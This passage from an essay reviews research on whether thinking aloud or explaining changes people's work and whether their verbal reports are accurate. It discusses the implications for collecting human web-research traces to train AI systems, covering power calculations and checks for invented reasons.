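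Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took them 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that pace, the full set would have taken about 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model released in 2024, coded the full set in under two hours for $74, or about 1.5 cents per attempt. It worked from written instructions and ten examples. A checking program looked for faulty arithmetic and sent bad graphs back for correction up to five times.

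Kappa doesn't suit graphs, so the researchers counted how many points and lines they would have to change to turn one coder's graph into another's, and adjusted for the graphs' size. All seven models they tried agreed with the two human coders less closely than the humans agreed with each other. Claude came close to the human level of agreement, and its graphs usually got the route to the answer right even when other details differed. But both human coders belonged to the research team, which also wrote the examples for the models. Outside coders might have agreed less, both with other people and with the models. Newer models may do better, but a researcher would need to check them against a hand-coded sample.

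The graphs suggest that many people failed because they overlooked a type of move. Players succeeded in only 20% of attempts at problems that require division, against 59% for other problems. Among those who failed a division problem, 47% never mentioned dividing, though they may have tried it without saying so. Players also followed the same two- or three-step sequences as one another far more often than a program making random legal moves did.

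Working backwards from 24 was rare, appearing in 9% of attempts. People who set one subgoal succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 53% for those who set none. Some problems have an obvious subgoal and may be easier for that reason, so the difference doesn't show that setting subgoals helps. The pattern was also weaker or not statistically significant when either of two other models did the coding. Those models made more errors, so Claude's result is probably the better one, but the finding is somewhat less certain because it depends on which model did the coding.

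### What coding thought as search assumes

Coding speech as a search graph means assuming that people move one step at a time between definite positions, using a known set of moves. Some thoughts don't fit this pattern, such as Wurgaft and colleagues' example, "There has to be some multiplication here", which narrows the search without being a step in it. The graph can't represent this remark, even though the remark may explain the next several moves.

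Backtracking is also hard to represent in a search graph. In the example above, the player returns to 3, 5, 6 and 9 after the first attempt fails, and the graph puts her at the same point as before, although she now knows that one route doesn't work. Van Someren and colleagues raise this problem for search graphs in general. If the points represent what a person knows, nobody can return to an earlier one without forgetting something. A model of the player therefore needs a separate record of the points she has visited.

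In the Game of 24 this matters little, because the numbers describe the position almost completely. In web research, someone who returns to a list of results after reading a page judges the same list differently. She may have learned a technical term, or begun to doubt a source she had accepted. If a developer's records treat the two visits to the list as identical, a model trained on them will have trouble learning why she chose differently the second time.

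Research also lacks the game's fixed goal and short list of moves. The question may change as people learn more, and there is often no agreed test for a correct answer. A complete search graph is therefore impossible for most real research questions.

Broader categories can still work. Van Someren and colleagues describe a study by Ronald Hamel, who asked architects to think aloud while they spent up to two hours designing a building and play areas for children. Hamel coded each remark by stage, such as getting oriented, carrying out an idea or evaluating it, and by the part of the design problem it concerned. His model specified which kinds of remark could follow which. In 12 transcripts, 2,818 of 2,829 transitions fitted the model.

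That is over 99%, but how impressive it is depends on how many transitions the model rules out, because a model that allows almost any transition will fit almost any data. Hamel's first version also had no category for remarks about how the building should look, so he couldn't code some material in the early transcripts. A scheme for coding web research is likely to have similar gaps, so it helps to try it on a few sessions first and keep a category for remarks that fit nowhere else.

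A coding scheme for web research could take the actions from the browsing log, where queries and page visits need little interpretation, and use human or machine coders only for speech. Useful categories might include saying what is still missing, judging a source, noticing a contradiction, revising the question and deciding to stop. Coders should also mark remarks that seem meant for a listener, such as "I'm choosing this one because it's a government site". A developer could then see how much of a think-aloud recording is explanation to a listener, and leave those parts out or train on them separately.

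Researchers should keep the original words alongside the codes. The code "judges a source" covers both "no, they're selling something" and "hmm, 2009", so a model trained only on the codes would not learn whether the person had noticed a commercial motive or an old date.

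## Testing whether talking or explaining changed the work

Even a carefully coded transcript may describe work that the person would have done differently in silence. Researchers usually check for this by comparing people who talk as they work with a control group that works silently, and they have done so in more than 90 studies, mostly with short puzzles. On average, thinking aloud seems to slow people down without much changing how well they do. Explaining has larger effects, and it can help or hurt performance.

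### What a silent control can show

Suppose 100 people research the same question, and a coin toss for each person decides whether they talk while they work. The two groups should then be fairly similar in skill, patience and prior knowledge. If one group gives much better answers, the likely cause is the talking, or something that came with it.

Asking people to think aloud can change other conditions of an experiment too. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* describes a medical diagnosis experiment in which physicians thought aloud to a researcher on the telephone, while the control group entered ratings online. A difference between those groups could come from talking or from having a listener. A good control group has the same room, instructions, time limit and observer as the group that talks.

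Researchers also need to keep everyone in the comparison. If they discard people who were asked to talk but went quiet, the remaining talkers are no longer comparable with the silent group, which still includes people who would have gone quiet if asked to talk.

The result is an average, so it can't show whether any particular trace is faithful. It can also be close to zero when people react strongly in opposite directions. For example, researchers who record people's work often also ask them to rate their confidence after each answer. Double and Birney (2019) report in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* that these ratings raised the scores of self-confident people on a reasoning test and lowered those of people with little confidence in their reasoning. Anyone who adds such ratings should therefore ask the silent group for them too, or test their effect separately.

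### The average effect of thinking aloud

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 comparisons between people who talked and people who worked in silence, involving nearly 3,500 participants. For thinking aloud, the correlation between talking and performance was r = −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than silent controls. All kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

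When the two groups are the same size and people get half of all answers right, the correlation equals the difference between the groups' success rates. An r of −0.03 then means that people get about 48.5% of answers right when thinking aloud and 51.5% when silent.

According to Hertzum and Holmegaard, the result for thinking aloud comes from 47 of the studies, with 1,995 participants. If we treat those participants as one sample, the margin of error is roughly ±0.04, so the true average could be anything from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about one. That rules out a large average effect, but not a modest one. Ericsson helped develop the theory that the meta-analysis supports.

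The average effect over many tasks is a poor guide to the effect on any one of them. Russo and colleagues, for example, found a gain on gambles and a loss on mental addition. The effect can also depend on age. Double and Birney describe an experiment by Fox and Charness in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern, by the equivalent of 11 IQ points. It had no such effect on younger adults, and it made no difference on three other tasks. Fox and Charness suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no evidence for this. A null result from students may therefore not apply to retired specialists whom a developer hires as demonstrators.

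Reading is closer to web research than pattern puzzles are, but most of the evidence on it comes from people reading in a second language. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, gave advanced learners of English short texts containing invented words. The 28 who thought aloud understood the texts about as well as the 46 who read silently, and were slightly better at recognising the new words afterwards. Wang (2005), in *Another Look at Reactivity in L2 Think-Aloud Protocols*, found that 15 Chinese students who thought aloud while reading English understood less than 15 who read silently, and recognised fewer of the phrasal verbs in the passage. Wang was repeating an experiment that had found no such harm among beginners.

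With 15 people in each group, a few unusually good or bad readers could easily account for Wang's result. The small gain in word recognition may still matter for research, because someone who remembers more terms from the first page has more words to try in the next query. Talking could therefore change the search without changing how well the person understands any single page.

### How large a test has to be

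In the Game of 24 study by Wurgaft and colleagues, the 60 silent players solved 53% of their problems, and people who thought aloud solved 49% of the same ones. If talking had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.067). Those who thought aloud also took longer, 125.1 seconds on average against 117.7, a difference that chance alone would produce much less often (p = 0.008).

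Although the study had 640 talkers, only 96 of them can be compared with the silent players, who received just three of the 20 sets of problems. If we treat every attempt as independent, the plausible range for the effect of talking runs from about nine points worse to one point better. This fits the meta-analysis quite well, since both results are compatible with a loss of three or four points, though neither establishes one.

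Two features of the study make the gap harder to interpret. Because of the three-minute limit, slower players would have solved fewer problems even if they were thinking in the same way. The comparison also seems to exclude the discarded recordings, most of which contained no relevant speech. Some of those players may have seen the answer at once and said nothing useful, and excluding them would make talkers look slower and less successful. Others may have been silent because they had given up, in which case leaving them out would make talkers look better.

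How many attempts would settle the matter? For two success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With rates of 49% and 53%, the test needs 7.84 × 0.499 / 0.0016, or about 2,450 attempts per group, but the silent players made 600.

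The formula also assumes that every attempt comes from a different person. Ten attempts by one person carry less information than ten by different people, because a good player tends to do well on all of them. If each person makes m attempts and the correlation between one person's attempts is ρ, the number of attempts needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.2, which is only a guess, the factor is 2.8. The test then needs about 6,850 attempts per group, or 685 people.

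The study needs far fewer participants if everyone does half the problems aloud and half in silence, because each person then serves as their own comparison. The table gives approximate numbers for both designs, using the same assumptions and success rates near 50%.

| Gap to detect | Attempts per condition, if independent | People in total, separate groups | People in total, everyone works both ways |
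|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 95 | 50 | 15 |
| 10 points | 390 | 220 | 60 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 880 | 250 |
| 4 points | 2,450 | 1,370 | 390 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 2,440 | 700 |

When each participant does one session thinking aloud and another in silence, the first can affect the second. Someone who has just spent an hour thinking aloud may keep working more deliberately afterwards, which would hide part of the effect of talking. Half the participants should therefore start in silence, so researchers can check whether their silent sessions differ from those of participants who thought aloud first.

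Small studies often report a null result as proof that talking had no effect. In *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy*, participants in two separate studies, only one of which used thinking aloud, scored 54.4% and 58.5% on the shared questions. The gap is about the same size as in the Game of 24, but the p-value was 0.458, and the researchers concluded that thinking aloud had not affected performance. They had not randomly assigned participants to the two studies, so a difference in ability could also have hidden a real effect.

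Godfroid and Spino argue that only an equivalence test can show that a method is harmless. The researcher decides in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say three points either way, and checks whether the whole plausible range falls within that margin. The range from the Game of 24, minus nine to plus one, fails this test and would fail even with a margin of five points.

### Two small studies with different results

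Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, asked 60 psychology students to interpret six line graphs, each relating three variables, such as maize yield, plant density and nitrogen level. One group thought aloud. A second group studied each graph in silence and then told the experimenter what they had understood. The silent group interpreted significantly more graphs correctly, although the task seemed easy to talk about and nobody had asked for explanations.

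Each group had only 15 people, and the two groups produced different kinds of evidence. When students talked, their half-formed ideas were recorded. If a student said something wrong and moved on without correcting it, the researchers marked the graph as wrong. A silent student could have the same wrong idea, drop it and report only the final version.

Ali and Peebles anticipated part of this problem and added a third group, who thought aloud and then gave a summary. These students are best compared with the silent ones, because both groups could present a finished interpretation. Ali and Peebles report that the silent group did better than the ordinary think-aloud group (p = 0.005), but they give no test of the silent group against the summary group. The silent students still ranked higher than the summary group, though a rough calculation from the published ranks puts the difference just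 short of significance. The paper also doesn't specify whether the researchers scored the summaries alone or everything the students had said.

The experimenter's prompts could have contributed too. When students who were thinking aloud said they couldn't understand a graph, the experimenter suggested interpreting the parts they could. But an interpretation that left out one of the three variables counted as an error. One student found the maize yield confusing, said the graph made sense without it, and then ignored it. The procedure for the silent group mentions no such suggestion.

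A fourth group thought aloud while alone in the room and did about as badly as the first, so the experimenter's presence is unlikely to explain the whole result. Talking may well have made the graphs harder to read, but the experiment is weak evidence of how much harder.

*Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) found no effect of thinking aloud on answers to ten trick questions. In one, you pass the person in second place in a race and have to say which place you are now in. "First" comes to mind easily, but the answer is second. The researchers recruited 99 people on a university campus and had 47 of them think aloud, with instructions not to plan or explain what they said. Before collecting the data, they had predicted that talking would not significantly reduce scores. Talkers and silent participants gave similar numbers of correct answers and of tempting wrong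 ones.

With groups this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was around 2.5 questions, which seems plausible for a ten-question test, that difference is 1.4 questions, or 14 percentage points. The study would usually have missed a loss of four percentage points.

The procedure may also have made the two groups more alike. After each question, everyone had to say whether the tempting answer had occurred to them. These repeated reminders that the questions contain traps could have made silent participants more careful, just as talking might. Byrd and colleagues repeated the study online with 102 people, but all of them thought aloud, so there was no silent group for comparison.

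### What happens when people have to explain

Looking for reasons helped people with the Tower of Hanoi, and explaining can also help them learn from a text. In a 1994 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues, eighth-grade pupils who explained each line of a passage about blood circulation to themselves learned more than a control group who read the passage twice. Self-explanation, as Chi calls it, seems to work partly because readers notice what a sentence leaves out and fill the gap from what they already know.

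Fox and colleagues' meta-analysis supports the general finding that explaining improves performance, although the size of the benefit is less clear. According to Hertzum and Holmegaard, the meta-analysis found that explaining accounted for 24% of the variation in performance, averaged over 27 studies with 875 participants. That would be a correlation of about 0.49, or a rise from roughly 25% correct to 75%, which is hard to believe as an average. The correlation may have been 0.24, in which case explaining accounts for about 6% of the variation. The rise would then be from 38% to 62%, still far larger than the average effect of thinking aloud.

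Explaining does harm when good reasons are hard to put into words. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated them. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe the general problem as a shift from looking for the best option to looking for the one with the best reasons. A searcher who has to justify each click might choose a page with an official logo, which is easy to defend, over a specialist's plain website that she vaguely feels is better.

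Explaining can also harm performance when time is short. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite an experiment in which people fought a simulated forest fire. Those who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who worked in silence. People who thought aloud came in between and did not differ reliably from either group.

The best-known harm from putting things into words is *verbal overshadowing*, in which describing something you have seen makes it harder to recognise later. In the original experiments, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery and asked some to write a description of the robber. Those who did were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a set of photographs than those who did an unrelated writing task.

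Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the work in many laboratories. By mistake, the first protocol had the tasks in a different order from the experiment they meant to copy, so they ran it in both orders:

- When people described the robber straight after the film and saw the photographs 20 minutes later, describing him lowered correct identifications by 4.0 points, averaged over 31 laboratories.
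- When people waited 20 minutes, described him and then saw the photographs immediately, the loss was 16.3 points, averaged over 22 laboratories.

The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing. The four-point effect in the first result was also hard to detect. None of the 31 laboratories could rule out zero on its own, so anyone counting significant results would have concluded that there was no effect. An online version with nearly 200 people per condition was also too small to detect it.

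Some of the loss may come from caution rather than poor memory. When people who had described the robber made an error, they were more likely than the others to say he wasn't there instead of picking an innocent person.

These experiments don't directly test thinking aloud. Ericsson (2002), in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, points out that participants had to describe every facial feature in detail for five minutes, whereas people who think aloud say only what comes to mind. He is right about the difference, so the finding is more relevant to some kinds of data collection than others. For example, a developer who asks demonstrators to describe each screen in full before they click is asking for much the same kind of description as participants had to give in the robbery experiments.

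Schooler and others have suggested that putting thoughts into words can also interfere with insight problems, which people tend to solve by suddenly seeing them in a new way. Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, asked half of their 120 students to move one line in a five-line picture of a deer so that the deer looked in another direction. Of those who worked in silence, 57% solved it, compared with 13% of those who talked. The other students had to replace letters with numbers to make a correct sum, and talking raised the success rate on this problem from 30% to 80%.

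These effects are very large for groups of 30. But each kind of problem had only one example, so the results may be specific to the deer problem or the sum. The experimenter reminded students in the talking group to speak after 15 seconds of silence. These students also had to explain the procedure they were following, so the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking aloud from the effect of explaining.

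Other studies, including two by Fleck and Weisberg and one by Gilhooly and colleagues, have found that verbalising did not harm insight problem solving. Kiyokawa and Dienes, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, reanalysed earlier data with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence for no effect from a lack of evidence. Kiyokawa and Dienes concluded that some studies had been wrong to report no overshadowing.

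These experiments suggest that asking people to explain is most likely to help when they have time and the task has steps or principles they can state, and most likely to hurt when they are in a hurry or depend on something they can recognise but not describe. Web research includes both kinds of work. Comparing the figures in two reports has clear steps, and explaining them might expose a mistake. Realising that the question rests on a false assumption may be more like moving the deer's line. Explaining would probably improve the comparison and might delay the realisation, but none of these experiments tested that.

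If explaining their work makes people do it better, the record is distorted as much as if it made them do it worse. A company that measures its AI assistant against people who had to justify every source may set the human standard higher than those people normally reach. The error would not be obvious from the transcripts, because they would show careful people doing good work.

### When accuracy stays the same

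Two groups can get the same number of answers right in different ways. In Byrd and colleagues' transcripts, about 80% of correct answers came with some sign of reflection (such as "1st obviously. No actually . . . 2nd."), and the rest came with none. If talking turned some quick correct answers into slow, reflective ones, the number correct would stay the same, so comparing scores with the silent control group would not reveal the change.

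Wurgaft and colleagues also checked whether the same problems were hard for both groups. The correlation between talkers' and silent players' success rates on each problem was 0.79. When they split the talkers into two groups of the same size, the correlation between those groups was 0.83, which is not reliably higher. So talking doesn't seem to have made some problems much easier and others much harder. This is better evidence than overall accuracy, but talking could still have changed the order in which people tried the numbers, because a problem that needs division could be hard in any order.

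Hertzum and Holmegaard recorded the eye movements of 32 people breaking four-digit codes, half of whom thought aloud. Without interruptions, the talkers made about 5% fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second than the silent participants. The two groups' success rates did not reliably differ. The researchers thought the talkers might be working more systematically and looking back less often, but the guesses people made did not support this.

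The same experiment included interruptions, which are common in real research but rare in studies of talking. Every 15 to 25 seconds, participants had to stop for a small matching task. Talkers took about 10% longer to respond. When the only signal was a white square on the screen, talkers solved 63% of the codes and silent participants solved 39%. When there was a sound, with or without the square, the groups did about equally well. The 24-point gain may not be repeatable, because each group had 16 people and there is no convincing explanation for the pattern. The delays do suggest that talking can affect how people switch between tasks.

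Almost all of these tasks were short. Hertzum and Holmegaard's sessions lasted two hours, but they consisted of 24 separate puzzles, most of which took a minute or two. Talking could affect a whole afternoon of research less, if people get used to it and return to their normal habits. It could also affect it more, because someone who says a plan aloud in the first five minutes may feel committed to it and base every later query on it. The slowdown could also add up. If talking lengthens the work by 6%, as in the Game of 24, someone with a fixed three hours loses about ten minutes, enough to read another source or two.

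A silent control group for web research has an advantage over those in most of these experiments, because software can log its searches too. Researchers can then compare how many queries each group made, which pages they opened and how long they stayed, as well as the quality of their answers. Graders should see only the final written answers and not know who talked. Running some sessions with a time limit and some without would also help show whether talking changed how people worked or only slowed them down.

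The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the test must detect. If each question takes an hour and everyone answers ten, half of them while talking aloud, detecting a four-point change in accuracy takes about 390 people and 3,900 hours. A ten-point change takes 60 people and 600 hours. Few collectors will pay for the larger test. A pilot with 15 people working both ways could still reveal a very large effect on accuracy. The logs may also show that people open fewer pages or check more sources when they have to talk, before the scores show a difference.

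## Testing whether people's reports are true and complete

Comparing people who think aloud with people who work silently can show that talking didn't change the work, but what people said may still be incomplete or wrong. A searcher could open the same pages in the same order whether or not she was talking, and still give a false reason for every click. To check her account, researchers need something to compare it with, such as a record of her eye movements or an influence on her choices that they controlled and she didn't know about.

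### Why invention is harder to repair than omission

Suppose people in a study open 1,000 web pages and give a reason for opening 600 of them. The log shows which 400 visits have no reason, so a developer can leave those steps blank. But if 60 of the 600 reasons are invented, they look like the rest, so nobody can pick them out and remove them without other evidence.

Invented reasons are especially harmful when they are all alike. If all 60 are "it was an official source", and only 60 genuine reasons are of that kind, half of the official-source reasons in the data are false. A model trained on this data would give that reason about twice as often as people really had it. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the new data would contain the same error.

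Omissions can also mislead, mainly when an analyst treats silence as proof that a thought never occurred. The psychologist Karl Duncker warned in 1945 (quoted by Ericsson and Simon) that a record of someone's speech is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it leaves out. An editor who fills the gaps with plausible reasons makes things worse, because the record then contains invented reasons.

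### Shoppers who didn't know why they chose

The best-known argument that people invent reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In what looked like a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to look at everything before choosing.

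Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what cause is plausible, instead of remembering what happened in their minds. The weave of a stocking sounds like a better reason to prefer it than its place on a table. On this view, people can be right about their reasons, but only when the real cause happens to be plausible.

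Their best evidence for this explanation comes from several experiments in which they described the situation to people who had not taken part and asked what would influence the result. These outsiders' answers closely resembled the participants' reports, including the mistakes. If the participants had been consulting a memory that the outsiders lacked, their reports should have been different and more accurate.

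These experiments can't show which individuals were wrong. In one of them, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such tests, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the words as a reason, and said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent". But about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, so their reasons may have been true.

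Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. We therefore can't infer from their results how often people's reports are wrong in general.

Ericsson and Simon replied that the participants had been asked for information they had never attended to. An effect of position shows up only when someone compares the choices of many shoppers. No shopper had made that comparison, so those asked about it had nothing to remember and had to guess. Some questions in the studies also gave so much background that people could answer them without consulting their memory.

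They add that many of the studies asked their questions too late, but this objection doesn't apply to the stockings study, because the interviewer asked as soon as people had chosen. The point about attention is more convincing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that the stockings study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, which is different from knowing how they went about making it. A shopper might correctly remember thinking that the last pair felt softest, without knowing that it felt softest because it was last.

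The reply depends on what the shoppers were attending to, which nobody recorded, and Ericsson and Simon admit that they can only speculate about it. False reports can't count against their theory if each one is taken as a sign that the person never attended to the information. A fair test needs separate evidence of attention, such as eye movements.

The two sides disagree less about practice. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are focusing on, what they plan to do and often the intermediate results of their thinking, which is what thinking aloud is supposed to record. But to answer a question such as "Why did you trust that site?", people have to explain what caused their judgment.

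### Reasons for a choice the person never made

A later experiment caught individuals giving false reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

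Two people saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raises this to at most 26%. People noticed no more often when the two faces looked very different. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Some participants praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had, so it can't have been their reason for choosing the original. Other explanations must have come from the original choice. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped scored the explanations for confidence, detail and emotion, and the scores didn't differ between swapped and genuine choices. A developer therefore can't expect to remove invented reasons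 by keeping only the confident and detailed ones.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people invent their reasons for genuine choices too. The similar ratings are compatible with this but don't establish it, since true and false reasons can sound alike. Some people may also have changed their minds when they looked at the new photograph, and so given true reasons for a new preference. Choosing between strangers' faces matters little to most people, so they may remember such choices less well than a decision about which medical source to believe.

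Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), but changed what happened after one of each person's three swaps. The experimenter returned the photograph face down and began a guided interview. The interviewer asked what the person had seen, heard and felt when choosing, and brought them back to that moment whenever they drifted into general explanations. Participants detected 80% of the swaps with this help, but did about as badly as those in the original experiment without it.

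So people can often recover a memory of a choice that they would otherwise misreport. But it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the interviewer's skill, because the guided participants also had time to recall the face before anyone showed them the wrong one. A comparison group could have held the photograph face down for just as long and tried to remember the face without help. Someone who notices a swap remembers the face, but the reasons they give for choosing it may still be untrue.

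In an interview after a search session, it seems sensible to ask people what they remember about a page before showing it to them again. If they see the page first, they may describe what they notice now rather than what they noticed during the search.

### What people forget, and what they add

Russo and colleagues tested concurrent and retrospective reports in the same experiment. Each of the 24 students did four tasks in four sessions, using a different method in each session. They worked silently in one session and thought aloud in another. In the other two, they solved each problem silently and then immediately reported their thoughts, with one of three aids: their answer, the original problem, or a replay of their eye movements.

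The table leaves out the replay condition because people in that condition were asked to explain why they had looked where they did. The statement counts are rounded averages per problem.

| Task | Change in accuracy from thinking aloud | Extra time from thinking aloud | Statements while working | Statements afterwards, seeing only the answer | Statements afterwards, seeing the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
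| Adding three numbers mentally | −14 points | 7% | 10 | 8 | 13 |
| Choosing between gambles | +20 points | 22% | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Anagrams | None reliable | 44% | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| Visual patterns | None reliable | 7% | 18 | 5 | 10 |

Only the extra time on gambles and anagrams was statistically reliable. The changes in accuracy didn't fit the theory very well. According to the theory, thinking aloud shouldn't affect how people choose between gambles, because they hold the numbers in mind in verbal form, whereas describing visual patterns requires translating images into words. Russo and colleagues suggest that students took more care over the gambles because someone would hear their mistakes.

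People who saw only their answer had little to help them reconstruct the problem, so the drop in their statements mostly reflects forgetting. The drop ranged from 25% on addition to 74% on the visual patterns. On addition, people lost 82% of their early steps but only 30% of their final ones, and the results for gambles were similar. Someone who compares the figures in two reports may therefore remember the conclusion but forget most of the comparison. But on anagrams and visual patterns, people forgot early and late steps at similar rates or forgot more of the late ones.

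The evidence that people made up steps is less direct. Students who could see the addition problem again when reporting afterward made about a third more statements than those who had talked while adding. (This difference is described in the paper's text as a decrease, but the table shows an increase.) Some of the extra steps were probably reconstructions, since anyone looking at three numbers can work out how they would add them. But the students who talked while adding may have had thoughts they didn't have time to say. Talking also made them worse at addition, so their reports are a poor standard for judging the ones given afterward.

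Expecting to be questioned afterwards also changed the students' accuracy on some tasks, mostly in the same direction as thinking aloud did. They may have worked more carefully, or tried to memorise a few steps so they would have something to say.

### Asking during the task or afterwards

People who test websites and other products have compared the two kinds of report more often than anyone else. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 42 comparisons from 29 studies. With either method, users completed about the same proportion of tasks and evaluators found about the same number of faults in the products. The only statistically significant difference was that people spent longer on the tasks when they talked during them, by 0.43 standard deviations.

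Asking afterwards usually makes the whole session longer, though. In a study by Peute and colleagues, people who talked while they worked took 50 minutes on average, while those who worked silently and then commented on a recording took 87. Across six comparisons, the average difference in total time was very large, but the results varied so much that the true difference could be zero. Hertzum still thinks the difference is probably real, which seems right, since watching a recording of an hour's work takes up to an hour. Watching the recording can also be unpleasant. Franz and colleagues stopped the sessions of three of five frail, elderly users who found it stressful to watch their own mistakes.

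The reports also seem to differ in content. People talking during a task tended to describe what they were doing, while people talking afterwards gave more explanations and suggestions. In one comparison, explanations and descriptions of problems made up 14% of remarks during the task and 44% afterwards. But two of the four studies that measured this found almost no difference, and the average difference was not statistically significant.

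The extra explanations may help a product designer, but they are less clearly useful as training data, because people are most likely to invent things when they explain their thinking. Finding the same number of faults in a website doesn't show that the users' accounts of their thinking were equally true.

In a study that Hertzum cites, Guan and colleagues checked people's accounts directly by comparing what they said afterwards with recordings of their eye movements. Of the on-screen items that people mentioned, 88% matched the sequence in which they had looked at things, 9% misstated that sequence, and 3% didn't appear in the recorded sequence. People therefore seem to be quite good at reporting where they looked, but eye movements can't show whether they are as good at reporting why they looked there.

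### Evidence that reports contain real information

People usually do what they just said they would do, at least in simple tasks. In the 1960s, Verplanck and Oskamp seemed to show otherwise. Their participants sorted illustrated cards into two piles, saying aloud the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put the card in the right pile 71.8% of the time but stated a correct rule only 48.4% of the time, as if they had learned something they couldn't put into words.

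But someone who doesn't know the rule will still pick the right pile half the time. If k is the proportion of trials on which people knew the answer, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718, so k = 0.436.

People therefore stated a correct rule about as often as they knew the answer. Dulany and O'Connell, whose reanalysis Ericsson and Simon describe, also compared each stated rule with what the person did next. People put the card where their rule required on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

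Reports may also help researchers choose between theories that fit the same behaviour. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, studied 72 people who thought aloud before each of 19 choices between risky options. For each person, a language model wrote small programs meant to make the same choices, tested them and tried to improve on the best one. The researchers ran this search ten times using only the person's choices and ten times using their words as well, and kept the best program from each set of ten.

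The researchers scored the programs on ten choices that the language model had not seen, with a penalty for complexity. Adding the words improved the score for 60% of people, and the average improvement was statistically reliable (p = 0.001). It also changed the type of program for 69% of people. The most common change was from programs that directly compare the values of the two options to programs that first combine the possible gains, losses and probabilities within each option.

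The better scores are the more important result, because they suggest that people's words contain information about their future choices that their past choices don't reveal. They don't prove that people described their thinking accurately, since a partly wrong description can still improve predictions. The test was also not entirely independent, because the search had used the same ten choices to decide which program was best, but this was true with and without the words. The change in program type is harder to interpret because the search involves chance. A second set of ten runs on the same choices might also produce a different type of program, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

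### When people misjudge their own speed

People can be wrong about their work even when they have the relevant numbers. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 experienced software developers to do 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. But the times they had logged for each task showed that they took 19% longer with AI.

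Ericsson and Simon's argument about attention helps explain this. No developer did the same task both ways, so none could remember the difference. They had to judge it from something else, perhaps how much effort the work took. A searcher's report that a tool saved her an hour is better evidence of how she feels about the tool than of how long she spent.

The study covers only AI tools from early 2025. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, it reported in 2026 that the logged times had also become unreliable, for a different reason. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the tasks on which AI would have helped most were probably missing. Even accurate times can give a misleading average when people choose which tasks to submit, and METR thought its new estimates understated how much time the tools saved.

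### How to check a set of traces

No single check covers both invention and omission, but a collector can learn a lot from a sample of a few hundred steps.

A good first test is whether a searcher's words help predict her next action. The researcher cuts the trace just before a click and asks two readers what the searcher will do next. Both see the current page and her earlier actions, but only the first sees what she has said so far. If the first reader is right 65% of the time and the second 40%, the words contain useful information. If both are right 40% of the time, the words may be true but add nothing that the log didn't already show.

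A third reader should get the words of a different searcher who was looking at the same page. If those words help just as much, the searchers may only be saying what anyone would say about that page. This check adapts Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. Only words spoken before the click should count, since people can easily make a reason fit what they have already done. The test can't detect reactivity.

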